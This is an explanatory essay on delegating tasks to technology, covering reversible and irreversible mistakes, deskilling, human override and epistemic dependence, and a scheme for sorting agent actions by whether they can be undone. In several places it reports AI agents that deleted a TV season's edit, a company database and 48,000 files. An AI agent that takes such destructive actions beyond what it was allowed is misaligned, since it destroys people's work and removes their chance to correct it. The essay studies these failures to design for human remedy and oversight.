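# Remediable and Irremediable Delegation to Technology: Keeping Mistakes and Losses Reversible

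## What delegation to technology is and what it means to remedy its failures

Delegation to technology means handing a task or decision to a technical system that carries it out without step-by-step direction. For example, an aircraft pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot works the controls to hold them, which frees the pilot to watch the weather or talk to air traffic control. The delegator is the person or body that hands over the task and stays answerable for it. In this example, the delegators are the pilot and the airline the pilot flies for.

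Delegation can lead to mistakes and losses. A mistake is a wrong act by the delegated system, together with its effects. For example, the autopilot may turn the aircraft the wrong way because a sensor is faulty or someone typed in the wrong waypoint, which wastes fuel and delays arrival. A loss is a decline in human knowledge, skill, authority or alternatives that follows from delegating. For example, a pilot who has hardly touched the controls during twenty years of perfect autopilot operation may no longer fly well by hand. A loss can occur without any malfunction, and no alarm signals it.

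Losing a skill matters most when the technology makes a mistake, because correcting the mistake may require someone who still has that skill, such as a pilot who can fly the plane by hand. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, warn that deskilling (the decline of a human skill because a machine now does the task) in fields such as aviation and medical diagnosis could leave society dangerously exposed if the AI malfunctions or is attacked. They do not treat every lost skill as harmful, though. The washing machine freed people, especially women, from drudgery, and their worry about AI is how fast old skills lose their value and who bears the burden. A loss becomes a problem when someone will need what was lost, and few households would pay to get their hand-washing skills back.

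Delegating is more than using a tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines it as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. A password or a spending limit is enough to give a machine authority, but accountability is harder to transfer because software cannot pay damages or lose its licence. The paper also acknowledges that existing frameworks lack satisfactory ways of assigning liability. The delegator therefore has to remain answerable, because otherwise nobody would be.

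People who delegate a task also leave some instructions unstated. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene points out that nobody controlling a walking robot decides where each foot lands, and nobody minds. Unstated instructions become a problem when the task is open-ended. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he should break no laws and not spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. A machine may not take these limits into account, so it can make a mistake by doing exactly what the delegator asked.

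### Remediable, reversible, compensable

A failure is remediable if people have the means to restore the earlier state exactly or to compensate acceptably for the damage. It is irremediable if they have no such means, or if the only means are too burdensome to use. A single action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state exactly, and compensable if they cannot but can offset its effects to an acceptable degree.

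If a booking assistant puts the wrong departure time in a traveller's calendar and she misses her flight, the failure can't be reversed because the plane has left. It may still be remedied if a seat on the next flight, a hotel room and some compensation leave her about as well off as she would have been. But if she was flying to see her father before he died, no amount of money can remedy the loss. Whether an outcome is acceptable is therefore a matter of judgement, and the judgement that counts is that of the person harmed, even if the airline may think a voucher is enough.

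Exact restoration can still leave harm behind. If a bank wrongly freezes an account and releases it a month later with all the money intact, the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. The freeze was reversible, but some of its effects still call for compensation.

How much people can undo depends on both the act itself and what they prepared beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an AI system that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. The same deletion is reversible if the producers have a good copy of the edit. If only the raw footage survives, editors can cut the season again, but late and at great expense. If the footage is gone too, they have nothing to work from.

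For this reason, lists of irreversible actions should be read with some care. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Their examples of irreversible actions are financial trades, deleting databases and sending emails to outsiders, while their reversible ones are drafting an email and flagging a database entry. Yet a trader can often sell what the machine wrongly bought and absorb the difference in price, which makes the trade compensable, and a deleted database can be fully restored from a recent backup. The email is the hardest of the three to undo, because an outsider has read it.

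### Four conditions of any remedy

Putting right a mistake or a loss depends on four conditions:

1. Someone notices the failure in time.
2. Someone can undo the effects or offset them.
3. Someone has the authority to intervene.
4. Someone has the ability to carry on without the system.

All four conditions must hold at once, as the example of the wrong turn shows. If the crew doesn't notice the error, the aircraft flies on towards whatever is in its path, even with an off switch within reach. A crew that notices still needs enough fuel to get back on course. The error also goes uncorrected if a first officer sees it but does not dare contradict the captain. This problem is common enough in aviation to have its own name, the "authority gradient". Tomašev and colleagues explain that the term describes gaps in rank or experience that stop people from communicating and so cause errors, and researchers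 have since studied the same thing in medicine. Finally, a crew that notices the error and has enough fuel, but cannot fly by hand, puts itself in greater danger by disconnecting the autopilot.

The conditions apply to a loss over a longer period. A pilot's skill fades too gradually to notice on any single flight. To restore it, an airline that notices the decline needs instructors who still have the skill, a manager with the power to order practice and pay for it, and some flights on which the crew flies without the autopilot.

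Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, up to a point. If a bank holds every automated payment for three days before releasing it, a clerk has a three-day undo window, the time during which someone can still reverse an action. The window does not help if the clerk has stopped checking payments. John Havens, who then directed an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is to tell people that the system works 99% of the time and that they need only sit there. He was referring to research that found that people stop paying attention to a system that rarely has problems, and then struggle to refocus when one arises.

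### Wiener's warning about speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot count on being able to interfere with a machine just because they made it. His example was a checkers program of the time that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He allowed that people may in principle come to understand how any such machine works, but they may do so only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless.

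Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because a person also needs a reason to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can halt production at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

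Wiener therefore warned that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

Wiener's warning is conditional, so there are two ways to respond to it. One is to get the purpose exactly right before starting. Wiener's stories of genies and magic wishes, and Greene's point about everything a manager leaves unsaid, suggest that people are bad at this. The other is to prevent the warning's condition from being met, by slowing the machine down, making its actions revocable, or getting the data to people sooner. Designing for remedy means taking the second approach wherever possible and requiring near-certainty about the purpose for actions where it isn't.

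The article's evidence is thin, consisting of a game-playing program, some folk tales and an imaginary factory. But the argument about time does not need much more, because it applies to any machine that finishes before its supervisor has understood what it is doing. Wiener added that the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. This applies to losses too, since a skill that fades over a working life changes too slowly for anyone inside the process to notice.

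### The power to decide again

Wiener was concerned with whether people *can* step in, while a principle from AI4People addresses whether they are entitled to. AI4People is a European initiative that began in February 2018 with a committee of 12 experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles and condensed them into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, which came from medical ethics, and explicability, which the committee added.

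The principle that bears on delegation is autonomy. In medicine, patients mostly lose autonomy against their will, when they can no longer decide for themselves, but people who adopt AI give some of it up willingly. Floridi and colleagues want them to be able to get it back. They argue that humans should keep the power to decide which decisions to take themselves. People may cede a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as the machine being more effective at it, but they should still be able to override the delegation, which Floridi and colleagues call "deciding to decide again". The autonomy of machines should therefore be "intrinsically reversible", as when a pilot switches off the autopilot and regains full control of the aircraft.

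Floridi and colleagues are not arguing against delegation, and they count the underuse of AI out of fear as a loss in its own right. They want to keep the grant of authority reversible, which is different from reversing the effects of what the machine has already done. Switching off an autopilot, for example, does not undo a wrong turn. For such effects, they separately recommend a widely accessible process to remedy or compensate for harm that AI causes, with accountability clearly allocated to people or organisations.

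The paper's account is weak where it requires only that delegation remain overridable "in principle". A pilot who can switch off the autopilot and is allowed to, but lacks the skill to fly without it, meets that requirement and is no safer for it. The paper's own warning about deskilling in aviation shows how this could happen. The paper also acknowledges that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is unevenly spread across society. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant never delegated that decision and so cannot take it back.

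A harder objection is that a human override may make things worse. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued to Conn that people are already too slow to meaningfully control algorithmic trading, and that they accept this as long as the machines decide well. They want to intervene only when the machine's decision differs from the one they would have made with enough time and data, and nobody knows how to reliably identify those cases. If he is right, the right to override is of little use by itself in fast systems. That is not a reason to give it up, because without it people could not act even on the differences they do notice. But for the right to be useful, people also need to get information in time, and the effects of the machine's decisions must be possible to delay or undo.

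### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with effects outside the conversation, such as changing files, moving money or altering accounts. It acts so quickly that a person may have only seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported on a coding agent that wiped a company database in nine seconds, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reported on another that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ranks agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure causes harm.

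Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents built on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the figures cover one provider over a few months. Each call was also classified in isolation, so a series of small edits, each harmless and easy to undo, would count as reversible even if together they ruined something that nobody could rebuild.

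## Telling a remediable dependence from an irremediable one

Dependence on a machine can also become hard to reverse through steps that are each easy to undo. A hospital that lets software read this week's X-rays can go back to its radiologists next week, but after twenty years it may have no radiologists left.

People depend on a technology when they can no longer do a task, or check its result, without it. The dependence is remediable while they can still find out that the system is wrong and can keep, relearn or replace what it does. It is irremediable when they have lost the knowledge this requires, or when no human ever had it. Being able to turn a system off doesn't make the dependence remediable. A company can turn off its payroll software at any time, but if nobody in the office knows how the software calculates overtime, nobody there can tell whether it underpays the night shift,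 or work out the wages once it is off.

### Three questions

Three questions help to tell which kind of dependence people are in:

1. Can anyone recognise an error without relying on the system?
2. Does anyone know how to do the task, or can anyone relearn it?
3. Is there a substitute, such as an older method or an independent system?

A dependence is remediable if someone can recognise an error and someone also has either the skill or a substitute. People who don't know that a system is wrong have no reason to use either one, as Wiener's bottle manufacturer found. Everyone notices an outage, so in that case only the skill and the substitute matter. An independent substitute also helps people catch errors. If two navigators work out a ship's position separately and disagree, they know that at least one of them is wrong.

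With a pocket calculator, all three answers are yes. Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 and gets 10,080 can tell that the answer is wrong, because 50 times 20 is only 1,000. Schools teach the method, and a second calculator costs little. People do get out of practice, and some tools are worse for this than others. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher reports a contrast that the complexity scientist David Krakauer draws between the calculator and the abacus. Skilled abacus users still calculate well without the abacus because they have built up a mental model of it, while calculator users are no better at sums than before. Even so, anyone who has lost their arithmetic to a calculator can relearn it.

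A town can remedy its dependence on satellite navigation, but a driver often cannot. A woman lost at night in a strange place will notice if the device sends her into a river, but probably not if it sends her ten miles out of her way. If she has no map and does not know which way is north, she has neither the skill to find her way nor a substitute for the device in the half hour when she needs one. The town has alternatives because its residents know the way and shops sell maps. London taxi drivers still learn the city's streets by heart.

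Some fighter aircraft, such as the Eurofighter Typhoon, are unstable by design, because an unstable aircraft can turn more sharply. Flight computers hold it steady with corrections many times a second. No pilot has ever been able to react fast enough to do this by hand, so no skill has been lost. During a flight the dependence is irremediable, and if all the computers fail, the pilot has to eject. Engineers accepted this and fitted several computers that compare results, so that the working ones can outvote a faulty one. On the ground, people understand the control software and can correct it, and the air force can fly other aircraft in the meantime.

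AI hurricane forecasts currently do well on all three questions. The US National Hurricane Center uses an AI model from Google DeepMind. Human forecasters compare its predictions with those of older models, and within days everyone can see where the storm went. But these safeguards depend on the older models and experienced forecasters. If the centre stopped running those models to save money and those forecasters retired, it would be in a much worse position, even if the AI model stayed just as accurate.

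Durante (2021) argues in *Computational Power* that computation changes existing habits, objects and institutions. Such changes are a common way to lose a substitute. The old method may survive on paper after the staff, suppliers and routines that made it work have gone.

### In principle and in practice

Most skills that people have lost are ones they could relearn in principle, so the practical question is how long it would take. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of this. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of the work that people delegate. Capability then changes at the rate

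dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half of the right-hand side represents learning, which is faster when people already know something and still do some of the work. The second half represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, represents what someone with no skill left can still learn through education. In a second equation, people delegate more whenever the machine is more capable than they are.

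Park and colleagues' model has two stable outcomes as long as the machine falls short of full human capability. People either keep their skill and delegate nothing, or lose it and delegate everything. In their simulations, average human capability collapsed once the machine reached about 85% of expert level. They conclude that the dependent state is practically irreversible because recovery time is on the order of 1/(αε), or 100/α, and they write that even removing the AI completely would not restore the skill.

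The paper's equation doesn't support that last claim. If people with no remaining skill stop delegating altogether (D = 0), they learn slowly at first but faster as skill returns, and their capability reaches one half after about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of 100/α. People in the model stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating to a machine that is better than they are. The skill would be permanently lost only if ε were exactly zero, with no teacher, manual or recording left anywhere.

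The evidence for the model is also weaker on recovery than on decline. Park and colleagues set the forgetting speeds from published studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, using one measured decline for each group, and they acknowledge that such a fit cannot by itself test the model. The role of ε is still worth taking seriously, because an organisation that can't keep everyone in practice may still be able to keep a good manual and two people who can teach from it.

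A lack of time can make a seemingly harmless dependence irremediable. Some recruiters, for example, receive an automatic score for each video interview. They are allowed to watch the recording, and might well disagree with the score if they did. But their employer doesn't give them enough time to watch, so in practice they can't recognise an error.

### Why users miss a system's errors

Philosophers call a user epistemically dependent on a system if the user cannot easily verify its outputs independently. This dependence is harmless until an output is wrong and the user has nothing to check it against.

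The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could judge his early-warning system's report using knowledge that didn't come from the system. On September 26, 1983, it reported with high certainty that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar could not have confirmed this in the first few minutes. After five minutes, Petrov decided that it was probably a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system. His best reason was that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and his understanding of how wars start did not depend on what the satellites reported. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

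The Dutch tax agency put its officials in the opposite position. Its software labelled some benefit applications as suspicious, and an official made the final decision. But managers had deliberately given the official as little information as possible. Although he could disagree with the label, he had no grounds for doing so, because he saw no evidence for it and had no other source to compare it with. The software wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality.

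The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases this as the decision-maker's inability to survey the steps from input to output in time. On that reading, opacity is usually a practical trade-off between the value of the output and the time and staff needed to inspect it. Opacity may also lie in the process itself, in which case more time and staff would not help.

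But people can depend on a system even when it isn't opaque. Suppose a program decides whether an applicant is a fraudster by flipping a coin. An official could understand the program perfectly and still be unable to tell which of its verdicts are wrong without information about the applicant. Explaining how a system works helps with some errors, but others require information from outside the system.

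Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of defeater, or information that undermines a reason for belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the source of the conclusion is unreliable in this case, whether or not the conclusion is true. Both were available to the crew of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, so it picked up a plane standing at an Iranian base and returned a military label. A warning about the range setting would have undercut the label. The airliner's climb would have rebutted it, because an attacking plane would not have been climbing. The ship's systems had recorded the climb, but they displayed it on a screen far from the one the crew was using to follow the airliner.

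Designers can prepare defeaters by listing the ways a system may go wrong and choosing a signal for each. If the input is unlike anything in the training data, the system can alert the user. If an image classifier labels an animal a cat, a separate program can check the audio for barking. A system that misses relevant facts, such as a job seeker's new qualification, needs a way for the person concerned to supply them. The hardest errors to catch come from correlations in the data that reflect nothing real. Researchers have built software that supposedly predicts criminality from photographs of faces. No signal inside such a system will reveal that the whole idea is baseless, so someone has to know the science.

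People are not good at spotting errors unaided. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when an AI gave misleading advice, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. The groups and tasks differed too much for the smaller drop to prove that expertise protected the second group. In the art task, the people who held up best against bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. Many of them seem to have been resisting the AI in general rather than recognising its errors.

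People who recognise an error may still not know the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's suggestions on questions where the AI had low confidence adopted 61% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. The questions were unusually hard, so the rates would differ in everyday use, but the results show why a remediable dependence requires someone who can do the task, or a substitute, as well as a way to notice errors.

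### When nobody can follow the machine

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn about dependence on systems that people do not understand. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026) quotes them as saying that avoiding it requires "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible". According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping out of human reach*, they see a growing gap between technical progress and human understanding, while AI tools keep getting better at analysing and predicting people. If they are right, AI will get harder to check while it gets better at telling people what they find convincing.

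A recent result in mathematics is evidence against the stronger view that opacity alone makes a dependence irremediable because people cannot correct what they cannot follow. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

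This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checking program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which takes no insight into how balls pack together. People wrote such programs, can read them, and can write new ones if they suspect a fault. They also have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure that the formal proof establishes what everyone thinks it does, but the statement is short. So mathematicians can rely on a proof that they can't check by hand and still have a way to find out if it is wrong.

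The example has two limits. A certificate establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why, so it gives little help to a mathematician who wants to adapt the argument to a new problem. More seriously, few tasks have such an exact standard of correctness. No program can check that a company hired the best applicant, and the company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Horvitz and West's worry therefore applies most strongly where the work is opaque and nobody can independently test the result.

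### Relying on other people

A critic may reply that none of this is new, because nearly everything people know comes from someone else. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, uses his own beliefs as examples. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He had no evidence for either belief, only good reason to think that someone else had good reasons for it. He thought this was enough to make a belief rational, even if the believer could not understand the expert's evidence. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

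Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and a group that analysed a third of it spent about 60 more. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the knower is the community, whose members may say "we know" but not "I know".

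His argument refutes the idea that everyone should be able to check everything. It also explains why a dependence can be irremediable for one person and harmless for the community. A patient who can't read her own X-ray can ask a second radiologist, but she would have nobody to ask if no radiologist could read it without the software.

Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that delegation to machines may break. The patient trusts her doctor, who trusts the radiologist, who has looked at the image. If the radiologist only passes on what the software reports, no person in the chain has evidence about the image itself. The radiologist may still have evidence that the software is usually right, which can be a good reason to use it. But the radiologist can't know from that track record whether the software is wrong about this image.

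Track records are also easier to obtain in some fields than in others. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "cognitive islands", fields in which only an expert can judge who is an expert. Outsiders can't test expertise in these fields directly, or indirectly through a connected field where they do have a test. Anyone can compare a hurricane forecast with what the storm did, so hurricane forecasting is not a cognitive island, but moral advice and literary criticism may be. If an AI surpassed every human in such a field, people would have no good way to confirm that it had, or to notice if it later got worse.

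Gaultier (2021) remarks in *When is epistemic dependence disvaluable?* that philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with depending on people or technologies, when anything is wrong with it. Based on the three questions, part of the answer is that dependence is bad when it takes away the means of correcting it. People may also dislike dependence for other reasons, such as the feeling of no longer knowing anything for themselves.

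### Writing, maps and the tools that made us

Another reply is that people have heard such warnings before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory and make readers seem wise when they are not. Writing probably did weaken memory, but few people would give up writing to get it back. Drivers with maps have less need to remember routes, and they don't miss having to remember them.

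Danaher doesn't think this removes the worry. He argues that technologies differ, so the effects of writing are poor evidence about the effects of AI, and that Socrates looks foolish only with hindsight, which nobody yet has about AI. Writing and maps were remediable all along. A reader can compare one book with another, a walker can compare the map with the hill in front of him, and people can still memorise long poems if they want to. People lose skills by relying on these tools, but they can still notice mistakes.

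On one philosophical view, there was never an independent human being whose abilities technology took away, so there is no earlier state to restore. According to Ferrara (2025), in *The machines never stop. On the slippery slope of artificial intelligence*, the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler held that humans and technology came into being together, each inventing the other. The German philosopher and physician Paul Alsberg had argued something similar in 1922. According to De Stefano, in *Rethinking Alsberg*, Alsberg thought that other animals adapt by changing their bodies, while humans adapt by handing the body's functions to tools, after which the body loses them. On his account, people have weak jaws because they cook and little hair because they wear clothes.

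If that is right, some dependence is irremediable but no cause for concern. Humans can't evolve large jaws again in time to cope with running out of gas. But a cook can taste whether the stew is done, and there are many ways to make a fire. People depend on cooking in general, and hardly at all on any particular stove. Dependence on a single company's AI model, whose errors only that model could detect, would be a concern even if humans have always depended on tools.

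Stiegler distinguished good and bad ways of handing over knowledge. In the good case, people put what they know into tools and writing, and later generations learn it from them. In the bad case, which he called proletarianisation, nobody learns it back, as when a worker tends a machine that contains a craft he never learned. Nony (2024), in *Proletarianization of the Mind*, and Ferrara both apply the idea to AI. Ferrara fears a gradual decline that is difficult to reverse, because using AI builds trust in it and trust leads to more use. That loop is plausible, but the studies he cites deal mostly with how individuals write, learn or take advice with AI's help, and they can't show what happens between generations. He also acknowledges research in which moderate use improved people's thinking, though he doubts that many people will keep their use moderate.

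### Which skills are worth keeping

Since nobody can keep every skill, people have to choose which ones to keep. Danaher weighs two views of this choice. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead thought that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking, which saves their attention for what matters. The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people who hand over their thinking may also lose the capacity for important thoughts. Danaher replies that losing one ability is no harm in itself. His bank's software tracks his spending, so he no longer tries to, and he saves more money than before. Carr's objection would hold in general only if the decline spread beyond the delegated task or affected an ability that people value for its own sake.

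Danaher's rule is to avoid AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, the decline is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. He thinks people can easily overstate the harm in other cases. He accepts that someone who relies on a network of devices will suffer if it breaks down, but he says total disconnection is rare and preparing for it may be a waste of effort.

That is reasonable for household budgets, and Danaher restricts his argument to personal use. The argument is less convincing for an airline or a hospital, where a rare breakdown can kill people. It also covers only cases where the tools stop working. People need the same skills when a system is running normally but giving wrong advice, and in that case they get no sign that they need them.

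*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people may let machines take over a skill unless it contributes to their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own lives, individually or together. The skills to keep are the general capacity to make informed decisions, the skills that sustain democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral judgement. On this view, pocket calculators and robot vacuum cleaners are harmless, but a student who has a language model write her first academic essay gives up a skill she will need.

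The proposal explains well why that essay matters more than the vacuuming, but its list of what to keep is incomplete. One of its supporting arguments involves an electromagnetic pulse, which would destroy electronic equipment. People would then urgently need to know how to pump water and set bones, but the list includes neither skill. It also omits flying a plane by hand, which doesn't increase a passenger's autonomy but may save her life. The category of what AI cannot simulate is also an unreliable guide, because it shrinks whenever AI improves, while people's need to make their own moral decisions does not.

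A person's role is a better guide for such practical skills. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes aiming for "governable dependence", which people can observe, which suits the person's role, and which leaves intact the abilities the role still requires. Someone who has to interpret a system's results, contest them, supervise it, recover from its failures or answer for it needs more of these abilities than someone who only benefits from it. The paper warns that such a person may stay formally in charge while losing the practical ability to act. It does not specify which abilities each role requires. A radiologist who signs off the software's reading, for example, needs to be able to look at an image and tell that the reading is wrong, and she has that ability only if she still reads some images before she sees the software's reading.

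## Sorting actions by whether their effects can be undone

A radiologist who notices that the software has misread an image can still correct the mistake, unless a surgeon has already operated. For many actions, a delegator can find out whether a mistake will be remediable by listing everything the system may do and classifying each action before giving the system permission to act.

Suppose an AI agent has eight tools for planning a company dinner. It can search for venues and caterers, read the guest list, and draft a plan and a budget. It can also book a venue and order the food, cancel either for a fee, and pay a non-refundable deposit. For each tool, someone has to write down what a successful call changes, who outside the company will see the change, who could reverse it and until when. The list has to cover everything the agent's passwords allow it to do, including actions nobody expects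 it to take. For example, an agent whose job is to label video files may have a password that also lets it delete them.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by their effect on the "world state", W, which covers everything outside the agent's own memory. An agent can always discard the most recent part of its memory, but it may not be able to restore the world as easily. In the paper's notation, exec(a) means carrying out action a, ∘ means "after", and id means everything is as it was.

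| Class | Formal condition | In words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, idempotent | exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), and W does not change | The action changes nothing in the world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| R, reversible | There is an a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| K, compensable | There is no a⁻¹, but there is a comp(a) that leaves W acceptable | A second action offsets the effects | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
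| X, irreversible | There is no comp(a), or its cost is prohibitive | Nothing practical helps | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The formula for the first class covers more actions than the description does. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and many idempotent actions, such as deleting a file, change something. Anyone who sorts tools this way should therefore go by whether the action changes anything, because the formula could put deletions in the safest class.

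Suppose the dinner agent has searched, drafted a plan, booked a ballroom and paid the deposit when the manager decides on an outdoor barbecue instead. The searches need no undoing, and the agent can delete the draft with almost no effort. But cancelling the ballroom incurs a fee, and the deposit can't be recovered. Zhai and colleagues' central proposition is that no planner, however good, can avoid these two losses once the agent has acted. Offsetting a conflicting action in class K always costs something, and a conflicting action in class X makes it impossible to meet the new request in full.

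The proof is short because the result follows directly from the definitions. The result is still useful to anyone who expects a more capable model to solve the problem, since even a very intelligent model could not get the deposit back. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce these costs is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. But a good planner can leave irreversible steps until last with the tools it already has. A better agent would have asked the manager to confirm the plan before paying. The proposition therefore covers only actions already taken, and an agent's skill still matters before it acts.

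### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also give each task T a single number, the reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in classes I and R) / (number of all available tools)

The dinner agent has three read-only tools, two reversible, two compensable and one irreversible, so its ratio is (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625. A ratio of 1 means the agent can undo everything it does.

The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it is based on the number of tools, not on how much harm each can do. It would still be 0.625 if the one irreversible tool paid the whole company's wages. It is also easy to inflate, since adding ten search tools would raise it to 15/18, or about 0.83, even though the agent could still lose the same deposit.

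The ratio doesn't show how often the agent uses each tool either. Zhai and colleagues infer from it that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs, or 7.5 in a 20-step dinner plan. This inference requires an assumption about use, such as that the agent picks every tool equally often. If the agent spends 18 of the 20 steps searching and drafting, and the other two booking a venue and paying a deposit, it takes only two actions with unavoidable costs.

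Their own experiment fits this objection. They ran agents on three simulated tasks with ratios of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the user changed the request partway through each run. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. With a ratio of 1.0, agents that rolled back and replanned scored 3.70, close to the 3.89 scored by agents that knew about the change from the start. The gap was wider at the lower ratios, but it shrank as the ratio fell, from 0.77 at 0.75 to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Each change was designed to contradict one particular earlier action, which may be why the number of risky tools mattered less than whether the agent had any.

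Sorting actions into classes also leaves out how much it costs to reverse them. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if undoing it costs no more than k. In the paper's example, a shopping agent has placed an order and wants the item back in its cart. Every step costs 1, except that returning an item costs 10. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart for a total of 3. After it ships, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, so the same reversal costs 12.

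Canonaco and colleagues also distinguish between a way of undoing an action that may work and one that is certain to. The item could sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, so a cost of 12 may be enough to restore it, but no amount is guaranteed to be. They suggest that an agent should consult a human before any action that has no acceptable guaranteed limit on the cost of undoing it. Their cost figures are invented, and a company would have to work out its own.

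### Relative reachability

An older approach does without a list of tools and measures how many possibilities an action closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked at DeepMind on agents that learn by collecting rewards. They subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward at each step:

total reward = r − β · d

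Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily d counts. A robot crossing a room saves little time by knocking over a vase in its path, so the penalty makes it go around. But a robot must break eggs to make an omelette, and in that case the reward outweighs the penalty.

The obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But the penalty then reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, and the agent has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, instead averages over all possible states:

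d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If the agent could have reached all ten states from the baseline but can now reach only seven, the penalty is 3/10 = 0.3. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps newly reachable states from cancelling out lost ones.

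In one test, a box blocked the agent's way in a small grid. Taking the shortest route meant pushing the box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. The agent took that route with the simple penalty, but with relative reachability it took a longer one that left the box movable.

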